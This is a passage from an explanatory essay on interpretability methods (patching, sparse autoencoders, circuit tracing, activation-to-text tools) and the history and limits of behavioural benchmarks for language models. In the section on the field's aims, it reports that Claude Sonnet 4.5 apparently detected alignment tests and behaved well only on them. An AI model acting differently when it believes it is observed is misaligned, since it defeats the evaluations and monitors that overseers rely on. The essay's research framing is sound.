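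(2 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5/7, or about 71%.

The rest of the network was still processing the Colosseum, so the copied numbers must cause much of the model's preference for Paris, which a probe could not have shown.

The patch does not establish whether the numbers represent the city, the country or the landmark itself. To find out, the researcher could apply the same patch to "The Colosseum is made of". If the answer changes from stone to iron, the patch carries the identity of the landmark and not just its city. Patching tests only the contrast between the chosen prompts, so a convincing result usually needs several contrasts.

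The percentages don't add up to 100 either. If the information passes through layer 10 and then layer 15, patching either layer might restore 5/7 of the effect. The total would then be 10/7, because the same information is counted twice.

Backup copies can also mislead researchers. Suppose two parts of the network each carry "Paris" and either is enough to produce the right answer. Ablating one has no effect because the other still supplies the answer, so a researcher might conclude that the ablated part plays no role. Patching that same part into the Colosseum prompt produces "Paris", which suggests that it is essential. Both results are correct, but ablation tests whether the part is necessary, while patching tests whether it is sufficient. In a study presented in 2023, Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. When they disabled the attention heads that copied a person's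 name into the answer, other heads took over that job. When an answer needs two parts together, patching either one alone may have no effect.

A patched network is also in a state that ordinary text might never produce, since part of it is processing Paris and part of it Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching along a chosen direction can activate a route through the network that is dormant on normal text. The output then changes as the hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason. Wu and colleagues replied that the structure is real. The disagreement is partly about whether a route that no input activates should count as part of how the model works, which more patching can't settle.

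The most worrying result concerns searches that learn where and how to patch. Sutter and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a search can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if it may use sufficiently flexible transformations of the activations. On a language task, they got a perfect score on a standard intervention test even though the language models they used had random weights and could not do the task. Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple transformations and testing on new kinds of prompt, but their conclusions then depend partly on what they count as simple.

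### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher who patches a layer needs some idea of what to look for. Sparse autoencoders became popular because they produce a list of candidate features without one. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second line, the decoder, uses f to build x̂, an approximation of the original vector. Each entry of f has its own direction in activation space (a column of W_dec), and x̂ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its entry, plus a constant vector. Training minimises

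loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer nonzero entries. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, f might have 262,144 entries, with 32 active at a time. Researchers then collect the passages that activate an entry most strongly, and a person or another language model writes a label for that entry.

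The reconstruction is never perfect, and it leaves out information that affects the model's predictions. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The penalty can also distort the features. Suppose a network represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for "begins with S" and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. An autoencoder could use two entries, for a penalty of 2λ, or learn one combined direction with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, so training favours the second. The entry for "begins with S" is then zero on "short", even though the network does represent the first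 letter. Chanin and colleagues documented gaps of this kind in 2024, and anyone using such a feature as a detector would miss those cases without warning.

Larger dictionaries also split features. One entry for dogs may become several for dogs in different settings, and it is hard to say which version the network "really" has. Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained several on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and reported in 2025 that about 30% of the features were shared. Many of the others may describe something real, but a researcher who finds an interesting feature should check that it appears again with a different seed.

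Autoencoders do even worse on the random-network test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B wrote explanations of 100 features from example texts. It then used each explanation to judge whether the highlighted words in other texts were the ones that had activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest.

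A random network has learned nothing, but its features can still be easy to explain, partly because it passes on information about which word it is reading. Most words are rare, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "serendipitous", and the label for it will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the labels' scores fell almost to chance.

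They also found a measure that did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random ones, most features were active on only one or a few words at every depth. So the usual scores test whether a label fits a feature, but not whether the feature depends on training.

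Results on practical tasks were also disappointing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team made the reconstructions more accurate but could not say how accurate they needed to be. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Attempts to use these features to make models forget chosen information also did poorly. Autoencoders did help researchers notice things they had not thought to look for.

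Autoencoders are probably most useful for finding features that suggest hypotheses, which probes and patching can then test. Anthropic was still developing new kinds of autoencoder in June 2026.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features describes the state of a network at one point. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how some features produce others. Its main component is a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding the activation vector it receives, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. It therefore approximates a step of the computation.

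Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in 2025. They replaced all of a model's MLPs with transcoders, then ran a prompt with the attention weights fixed at the values from the original model. They added a correction wherever the transcoders were wrong, so that the replacement gave the same output as the original on that prompt. With attention fixed in this way, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

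effect = (activation of the first feature) × (direction it writes) · (direction the second one reads)

If the first feature has an activation of 2 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.6, the first feature contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the second. A program calculates this for every pair of active features, discards the weak links and draws the rest as a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer.

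Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They found that features for "rabbit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed those features, the model ended the second line with a different word. This intervention is important because a graph is made by studying a substitute model, so on its own it is only a hypothesis about the original.

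Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model is a fairly rough substitute for the original. Without the corrections, it predicted the same next word as the original in about half of cases. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are the successes. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* sensibly tests the method on a case where researchers already know the answer.

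Fixing the attention weights also leaves unexplained why the model attended to one word and not another. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to fill this gap in GPT-2, a much smaller model, by also training transcoders for the attention calculation. About 10 to 20 features per token are enough for a working approximation of where each head attends.

Graphs like these cover one prompt at a time. A more ambitious goal is to read the connections between features for all prompts at once, as a programmer reads code. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this is hard even with a perfect list of features. Features in superposition have overlapping directions, so the dot product in the formula above is rarely zero. A feature for the *Titanic* may therefore have a strong accidental connection to one for a Python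 keyword, which has no effect because the two features are never active together.

Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. Anthropic had already found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. In the new study, Turner and colleagues score each connection in a one-layer transformer by how much it affects the output and whether the effect is helpful. If researchers could identify the interference reliably, they could delete it and read what remained. They are still working on this in a one-layer model, while the models whose reasoning people argue about have dozens of layers.

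### Translating activations into words

Features need labels, and labels take work. Several newer tools skip that step and produce words directly.

The simplest is the logit lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives the formula as

W_U norm(h)

where h is the residual stream at some layer, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for each token. The result is the next token the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing. It often looks like nonsense in early layers, because the model has not yet moved the information into the directions that W_U reads.

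The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds a correction for what the later layers usually do. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change to each number in an earlier vector changes each number in a later one. Researchers average these tables over many positions in ordinary text to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens is W_U norm(Jh).

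A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the current vector is (1, 0), and the model outputs "Norway" when its final vector points towards (0, 1). The logit lens gives "Norway" a score of 0 because the two vectors are at right angles. If the later layers, on average, turn each unit of the first number into a unit of the second, then Jh is (0, 1) and "Norway" scores 1. If the prompt was about the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo, this score may reflect an intermediate step that the model never outputs.

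This shows only that, on average in ordinary text, activity like this tends to push the model towards saying "Norway". The later layers may treat it differently in this prompt. The average can also be poor, because some positions contribute very noisy tables. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce bad readings. It was better than the original at recovering intermediate steps that the model uses in its reasoning. Both versions produce only single tokens, though, so they might show "Norway" and "money" but not how the model relates them.

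*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the paper's main claims and expects the lens to be useful but limited, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour. A commenter on the review who tested the lens found its readings legible and free of invention but "not yet proven better than word counter". A word counter is a good baseline to require, because a lens that shows "Norway" on a passage full of fjords adds little to the passage.

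Activation oracles can give fuller answers. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. To train one, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might tell the target model that the user is a nurse, save its activations from a later part of the conversation, and train the oracle to answer "nurse" when asked about the user's job.

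Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, see this need for known answers as the approach's central weakness. People most want to ask about a model's hidden plans or suspicions, but nobody knows the correct answers to those questions, so the oracle has to generalise from easy questions to hard ones. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it may guess "nurse" from a trace of the word "ward" even if the target model never drew that conclusion.

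Their alternative, at Anthropic, needs no answer sheet. It uses two copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text helps the reconstructor get closer. This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of features.

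The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To discourage that, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of ordinary text, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Training on the summaries alone gave 0.3–0.4. Full training raised this to 0.6–0.8, so the text still leaves out 20–40% of the variation in the activations.

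The texts also contain invented details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details are often wrong, while the general theme is usually right. One likely reason is that the wrong king's name still helps the reconstructor find roughly the right region of activation space, so training does little to penalise the error. They advise readers to look for themes and put more trust in a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

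One way to check a reading of something the model never said is to edit the reading and see whether the model's output changes. The researchers took the reading of Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the "grab it" line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations. When the addition was strong enough, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is decent evidence that the reading had something to do with the model's plan, but a reader can't assume that any given sentence in it describes something the model is using.

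In another case, the supporting evidence came from the training data rather than the network itself. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been the trigger, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The readings led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English next to answers still in the original language. A false reading would have been unlikely to lead them there.

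*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that these tools fail both as explanations and as monitors, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence, and the verbaliser can hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor. The first objection is correct, so these tools don't identify a mechanism. The second is too strong for investigations like the Russian one, where researchers could confirm the reading by other means, but it matters much more for a monitor that has to raise an alarm without that confirmation.

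### What the field now aims for

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda and colleagues now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal. They say researchers can easily fool themselves without such tests, and their account of the year they spent working on autoencoders is a good example.

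They based the new approach on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misbehaviour on a set of alignment tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that detection from its activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

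Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. For most of its history, it had tried to decompose networks into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Part of the reason is urgency, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and its text therefore shows less of how it works.

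The other reason is that, according to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Lindsey adds that Anthropic's production monitors are beginning to rely on such translations. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which seems right given a steering check that works half the time.

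Neither team thinks deeper understanding is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that the ambitious programme would succeed with more time. One commenter on their post objected that planning research around its expected payoff steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both may be right, but on different timescales, and a company about to release a model has to work on the shorter one.

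*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every project has to beat simple methods that never look inside the model, only work that wins those comparisons will survive, and it may not explain anything. This is a real problem for anyone interested in machine cognition. For example, Anthropic's researchers could lower Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by subtracting a vector, without having to know how the model recognises a test or what else the vector represents.

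Others think the ambitious goal is closer than it looks. Cammarata considers most neurons readable and wants researchers to study them and their circuits directly, using AI agents to run many experiments. If agents can do that reliably, the number of parts in a large model becomes much less of an obstacle, although somebody still has to check the agents' explanations. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that the project shouldn't be written off, because people once mocked neural networks themselves as a dead end.

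## Why benchmarks became the default evidence

Barez and colleagues call behavioural evaluation the default way of assessing deep learning systems. Very few claims about what language models can do rest on probes, patching or autoencoders. The difficulty of interpreting large networks helps to explain this, but behavioural evaluation is much older than foundation models. It spread in the 1980s, when funders and researchers wanted to know which projects in speech recognition and translation were making progress.

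### The common-task method

*50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) credits much of machine learning's success to the common task framework, a term coined by the linguist Mark Liberman. An organiser picks a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and collects examples with the right answers, publishing most of them as a training set and keeping the rest hidden as a test set. Competitors use the training set to build whatever program they like and send it to a referee, who runs it on the test set and reports a single score, which is ranked on a public leaderboard.

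The score is usually an average,

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if the program got example i right and 0 if it did not. Competitors have never seen the test examples, so memorising the training set does not help. If the test examples are a random sample from the same source as future ones, the score also estimates how often the program will be right on those. The estimate improves with the square root of n. A program that scores 95% on 10,000 examples has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way, while one that scores 80% on 500 examples has a margin of about 3.5.

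Netflix ran a contest of this kind from 2006 to 2009, offering $1 million for better predictions of how subscribers would rate films. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, describe how the company published about 100 million ratings and kept another three million secret. It used half of the secret ratings for a running leaderboard and the other half only to pick the winner. A team that had tuned its program to the leaderboard, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scored best, would have lost that advantage in the final round.

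### From speech recognition to agents

*More than Marketing?* (2024) recounts how the first benchmarks helped buyers compare an increasingly varied range of computers. A few benchmarks for pattern recognition appeared in the late 1950s, but they largely fell out of use in the 1970s, and language researchers worked more informally. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) said that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used to give out "patient money" without asking for deliverables. Researchers showed each other small demonstrations and judged them by eye, and one recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?"

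Impressive demonstrations did not always lead to working systems. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed machine translation research for the US government and decided the field was prone to "glamor and deceit". According to Donoho, Pierce's verdict reduced American work on the subject to almost nothing for decades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) mentions a 1966 project in which students were to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer.

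In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, found a way to fund speech recognition that sceptics like Pierce could accept. The US standards agency would supply shared recordings, and Wayne would grade projects by how well they recognised the speech. One resulting dataset, TIMIT, contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences. Kenneth Church, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, recalled that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour.

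Accounts differ on how this affected AI as a whole. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a long funding winter to DARPA's first speech benchmark in 1987, on which the best AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods. Barocas and colleagues think that the winter had already begun and that Wayne's tests offered a way out of it. Both accounts could be right if the tests discredited one kind of research but helped another recover.

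Machine learning researchers took up the idea at about the same time. David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online in 1987. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, explains that researchers had long split data into training and test sets, but that reusing the same sets as benchmarks was new in machine learning. Later benchmarks used larger and vaguer tasks.

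| Benchmark | What the system receives | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIMIT (1988) | A recording of a sentence | Identifying the speech sounds |
| MNIST (1998) | An image of a handwritten digit | Naming the digit |
| ImageNet contest (2010) | A photograph | Naming the object, out of 1,000 categories |
| GLUE (2018) | English sentences, in nine tasks | A high average across the tasks |
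| MMLU (2020) | An exam question with four options | Choosing the right option |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | A software project and a bug report | Changing the code so that hidden tests pass |

ImageNet made benchmarking famous. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other entries in its competition, and much of the field switched to deep learning.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, point out that the early shared tasks were narrow and practical. For example, developers tested speech transcription systems on transcribing speech. GLUE's creators presented their later set of language tests as a test of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues criticise benchmarks of this sort because they tend to combine whatever tasks are easily available to the people who build them. Treating a high score as evidence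 of understanding therefore requires a further argument that the tasks represent understanding, which is a question of construct validity.

MMLU dropped two more parts of the original method, the shared training set and the hidden test, and kept only the shared questions, the metric and the ranking. Hardt discusses the change in an essay, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Each company now trains on its own huge collection of web text, and anyone can download MMLU's 14,042 questions.

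The newest tests evaluate models as agents. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes a shift from prompts containing a few worked examples to sandboxes, closed computing environments in which a model can use tools over many steps. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of this kind, in August 2024 and retired it eighteen months later.

### Why scores won

Benchmark scores are easy to produce and compare. In Liberman's experience, which Donoho summarises, error rates on a shared task fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. If the rate falls by 10% a year, about a third of the original errors remain after ten years. Researchers can detect such small improvements only if everyone uses the same test.

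A study by Recht and three colleagues shows how much a score depends on the test set. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by an amount equivalent to about five years of progress. If two laboratories had each collected their own images, they could not have told whether a better score came from a better model or an easier test.

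Benchmarks take little work to run only when their answers are easy to grade, though, and such benchmarks are becoming rarer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic reasoning test as a set of text-only problems that take human experts several hours to solve but have easily checked answers. Such tests are no longer hard enough for current models, and some of the replacements will be harder to grade. Another model can act as the judge, but Hardt reports that if the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias is worth no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers.

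The same test also works for any architecture. In February 1999 the MNIST leaderboard listed error rates of 12% for a simple linear classifier, 5% for a program that compared each digit with its nearest neighbours, and 0.7% for a neural network. These programs have almost nothing in common internally, so their error rates are much easier to compare than their mechanisms.

However, a test can favour some architectures. Support vector machines did about as well as neural networks on the digit tests of the 1990s, which Barocas and colleagues give as one reason interest in neural networks declined. Neural networks later did clearly better than other methods on ImageNet, a harder task. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that today's benchmarks suit deep learning, whose accuracy rises reliably with scale, and that this helped push out other approaches after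 about 2014.

A referee also doesn't need a theory of how a program works to score it. Pierce had complained that linguistic theories impressed researchers whose systems could not translate. Once systems were scored, researchers could do without such theories. Barocas and colleagues note that researchers with the best results in Chinese-to-English translation may even point out that none of them speaks Chinese, as evidence that they didn't tailor the system to the language.

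Benchmarks score a model's answers without requiring any account of what happens inside it. This is convenient for foundation models, because two people who disagree about whether a neuron has one meaning or several can still agree that an answer is correct. But it also means that the score doesn't explain how the model produced the answer.

Independent checks of the leading models are almost entirely behavioural because outsiders rarely have another option. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of the latest models and that much research concentrates on behaviour. A customer who pays to use GPT-6 Astra can send it questions and read the answers, but cannot record its activations, train a probe on them or copy them from one prompt to another. Anthropic's staff can do all this with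 Claude, but outsiders can't repeat their experiments.

Findings about a model's internals may also go out of date. Shiller and colleagues think research on last year's open models is of uncertain value for understanding this year's models. A new model has new weights, so an autoencoder trained on its predecessor will probably not fit it, and researchers have to look for the features again.

Behavioural findings age quickly too. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that Owen Queen and James Zou tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker. So this argument for behavioural tests is not as strong as it looks. Their real advantage is that researchers can quickly put the old questions to a new model, whereas tracing a circuit again may take months.

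Finally, funders, journals and companies reward high scores. A researcher interviewed in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* summed up DARPA under Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001, as "show me the metrics". Freiesleben and Zezulka write that academic machine learning researchers largely have to justify a new algorithm by beating the best existing score. Koch and Peterson argue that when only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods.

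The commercial rewards are larger still. Hardt describes chief executives reciting their models' MMLU scores to shareholders. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, says that AI companies promote new models with coding scores and that other companies use those scores to decide which tools to buy.

These incentives explain why benchmarks spread, but they don't show that benchmarks measure cognition. That doesn't matter when people only need accurate outputs. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for models that predict the structure of proteins, after their system had far outperformed earlier methods in a contest that began in 1994. Biologists wanted accurate structures, and the contest measured how accurate the predictions were. But accurate answers alone don't show whether a language model reasons.

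### Experiments from psychology

Psychologists have much more experience with that kind of question. They can't observe a thought directly, so they infer it from behaviour. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), describe more than a century of such work on animals, which researchers later extended to bees and octopuses and, more controversially, to plants and slime moulds.

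In a post for a Cambridge research centre, Voudouris retells a story from the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes about a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing down the latch with its paw. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people or learned by trial and error. All three explanations fit what Romanes described, but they lead to different predictions. A cat that understood latches could probably open a slightly different door, while one that had learned by trial and error would probably fail. An experimenter could therefore learn more by changing the door than by watching the cat open the same one repeatedly.

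In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz applied this approach to GPT-3, using classic experiments from cognitive psychology. One describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. The model did better than people at a gambling task, but it did badly at causal reasoning, and small changes to the written problems could lead it to wrong answers.

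Thilo Hagendorff called the approach "machine psychology". He and two colleagues gave models new versions of trick questions, such as the one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. As models grew, they gave the tempting wrong answer, 10 cents, more often, until the ChatGPT models mostly gave the right one, 5 cents. On a benchmark, 10 cents and 37 cents would be equally wrong, but only the first suggests that the model is making the same mistake as a hurried person. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist, proposed using methods from research on young children to find out what abstractions lie behind a model's behaviour. Infants can't explain their answers either, so experimenters must design tasks that rule out simpler explanations.

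A benchmark differs from a controlled experiment mainly in that it compares several models on the same questions, rather than one model's answers under two conditions. Ideally, those conditions differ in a single respect, which researchers choose because rival explanations predict different results when it changes.

Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* describes an example from Tom Griffiths of Princeton. The ROT13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and people often use it online to hide spoilers. ROT12 moves each letter 12 places and is much rarer. A program that really shifted the letters should do about equally well on both, but GPT-4 could decode ROT13 and failed on ROT12.

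Suppose one model decodes 80% of ROT13 messages and 10% of ROT12 messages, while another decodes 45% of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, each model scores 45%. A leaderboard would show a tie, although only the first model's accuracy depends heavily on the cipher.

Griffiths concluded that GPT-4 was not actually shifting letters step by step. The experiment makes it very unlikely that the model used a general procedure that works equally well for any shift. But a model might have learned through practice to shift letters by 13 places and never learned to shift them by 12, which would produce the same result. Testing every shift from 1 to 25 would help, because a model with an unreliable general procedure might sometimes succeed at neighbouring shifts, while one that had only learned to shift by 13 would not.

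A control can also change the right answer while leaving most of the text the same. Voudouris describes a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several language models correctly answered that someone who read the label without looking inside would expect chocolate. When a researcher made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate. This is good evidence that those models were not tracking what the person could see in this story, even though their first answer was right.

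### What the behavioural approach can claim

Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks but still defends them because of a result that surprised many statisticians. Textbooks say that researchers should keep the test set private and use it only once. In practice, researchers published popular test sets online and used them tens of thousands of times, so their programs should gradually have become good at only those examples.

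However, when Recht and colleagues built their new test sets, the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Rankings carry over from one dataset to another although accuracy figures do not, and Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

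This is strong evidence for image classifiers, which had all trained on the same data. Language models train on different data, so a worse model may rank above a better one because its training included more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model briefly on the same task-specific examples before testing it. This makes the ranking fairer, but the tested models then differ slightly from the ones people use. It also requires permission to train the models, which companies may not give.

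Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average place over five tasks, and model A beats model B on three of them. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Suppose a weak model, C, then joins the ranking and comes last on those three tasks but second, between B and A, on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed. Averaging scores instead of places would avoid this problem, but it would give more weight to tasks with a wider spread of scores.

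Even a perfectly stable ranking shows only which model gets more answers right, not how it gets them. Hardt's defence supports choosing one model or architecture over another, but it isn't meant to show that the winner understands anything.

Another defence is that behaviour is what affects people. Someone who installs a program written by a model needs the program to work, and a patient who follows a model's medical advice needs the advice to be sound, however the model produced them. A test is useful for this purpose if it predicts what the model will do in practice. Voudouris gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads with different numbers of bends and in different amounts of fog. Researchers can use the pattern of successes and failures to estimate how well the car handles bends and fog, and then predict how it will do on a winding road in thick fog, which they could not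 do from an average over all the test drives.

Users need not rely on benchmarks even for this. Lambert recalls that when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the differences in their headline scores were tiny and did not settle which one to use. People learned to tell the models apart by using them, especially on long tasks. This is still behavioural evidence, and it is probably better than the leaderboard for someone choosing a tool. It supports predictions about how a model will act, which can be accurate without any theory of its cognition.

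*In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) makes a more ambitious case for studying both the behaviour and internals of language models as objects of scientific interest. One objection is that language models are only tools, so experimenting on them is like experimenting on toaster ovens. Trott answers that the people who built the first toaster ovens presumably knew how they worked, whereas nobody designed the abilities of language models in that way. In Trott's analogy, if someone had accidentally connected some wires and produced toast, people would have rushed to find out why.

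He also thinks that models can help settle questions about people. One theory holds that children learn to reason about other minds partly through language, from words such as "know" and "believe". Trott and his colleagues found that GPT-3, which had learned only from text, was somewhat sensitive to what characters in a story knew, though less so than human participants. This helps measure how much of the skill text alone can teach, even if GPT-3 used a different method from people, because the question is what information the text contains.

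Claims about the model's own cognition need more support. Trott asks researchers to specify which ability they want to measure, explain why their test measures it, and limit their conclusions accordingly. The cipher and popcorn experiments come closer to this than a leaderboard does, because each tests one explanation against an alternative and could have supported either. Trott accepts even a screenshot of a single conversation as evidence, but warns that people on both sides treat such screenshots as proof that a model has or lacks an ability.

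## How a test score becomes a claim about an ability

The claim that a language model can reason mathematically goes well beyond the fact that it correctly answered 95% of a set of school maths problems. To get from the score to the claim, researchers have to define the ability, choose a task that needs it, collect questions, score the answers and interpret the result, and they make an assumption at each step.

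### From reasoning to a percentage

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a useful example of these steps because it is popular and fairly well made. It consists of word problems for schoolchildren, similar to this invented one: "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 and gives half of the rest to a neighbour. How many are left?" A program checks whether the model's final number is 13, but not how the model reached it.

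*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as a worked example and describes the ability it is meant to test as multi-step mathematical reasoning.

| Step | In GSM8K | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to definition | "Reasoning" becomes solving problems in several steps with basic arithmetic | The definition captures what people mean by the word |
| Definition to task | Word problems with a numerical answer | Solving them takes reasoning, and no other skill decides the result |
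| Task to items | Problems that annotators wrote from varied starting examples | These problems are typical of all those that fit the definition |
| Items to score | The share of final answers that match exactly | The program recognises every right answer, and all items deserve equal weight |
| Score to claim | "The model can reason mathematically" | The result holds beyond these items, and the model reached its answers by reasoning |

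The choice of task supports the claim less well than it seems to. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, acknowledge that its problems also require reading comprehension, and a model that plans every step correctly will still get the baker's rolls wrong if it calculates 12 × 8 as 98. They gave their own model a calculator to prevent such errors. Other testers may not, so two laboratories could report different scores for the same model. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as (12 × 8 − 70) / 2, which the scoring program would work out.

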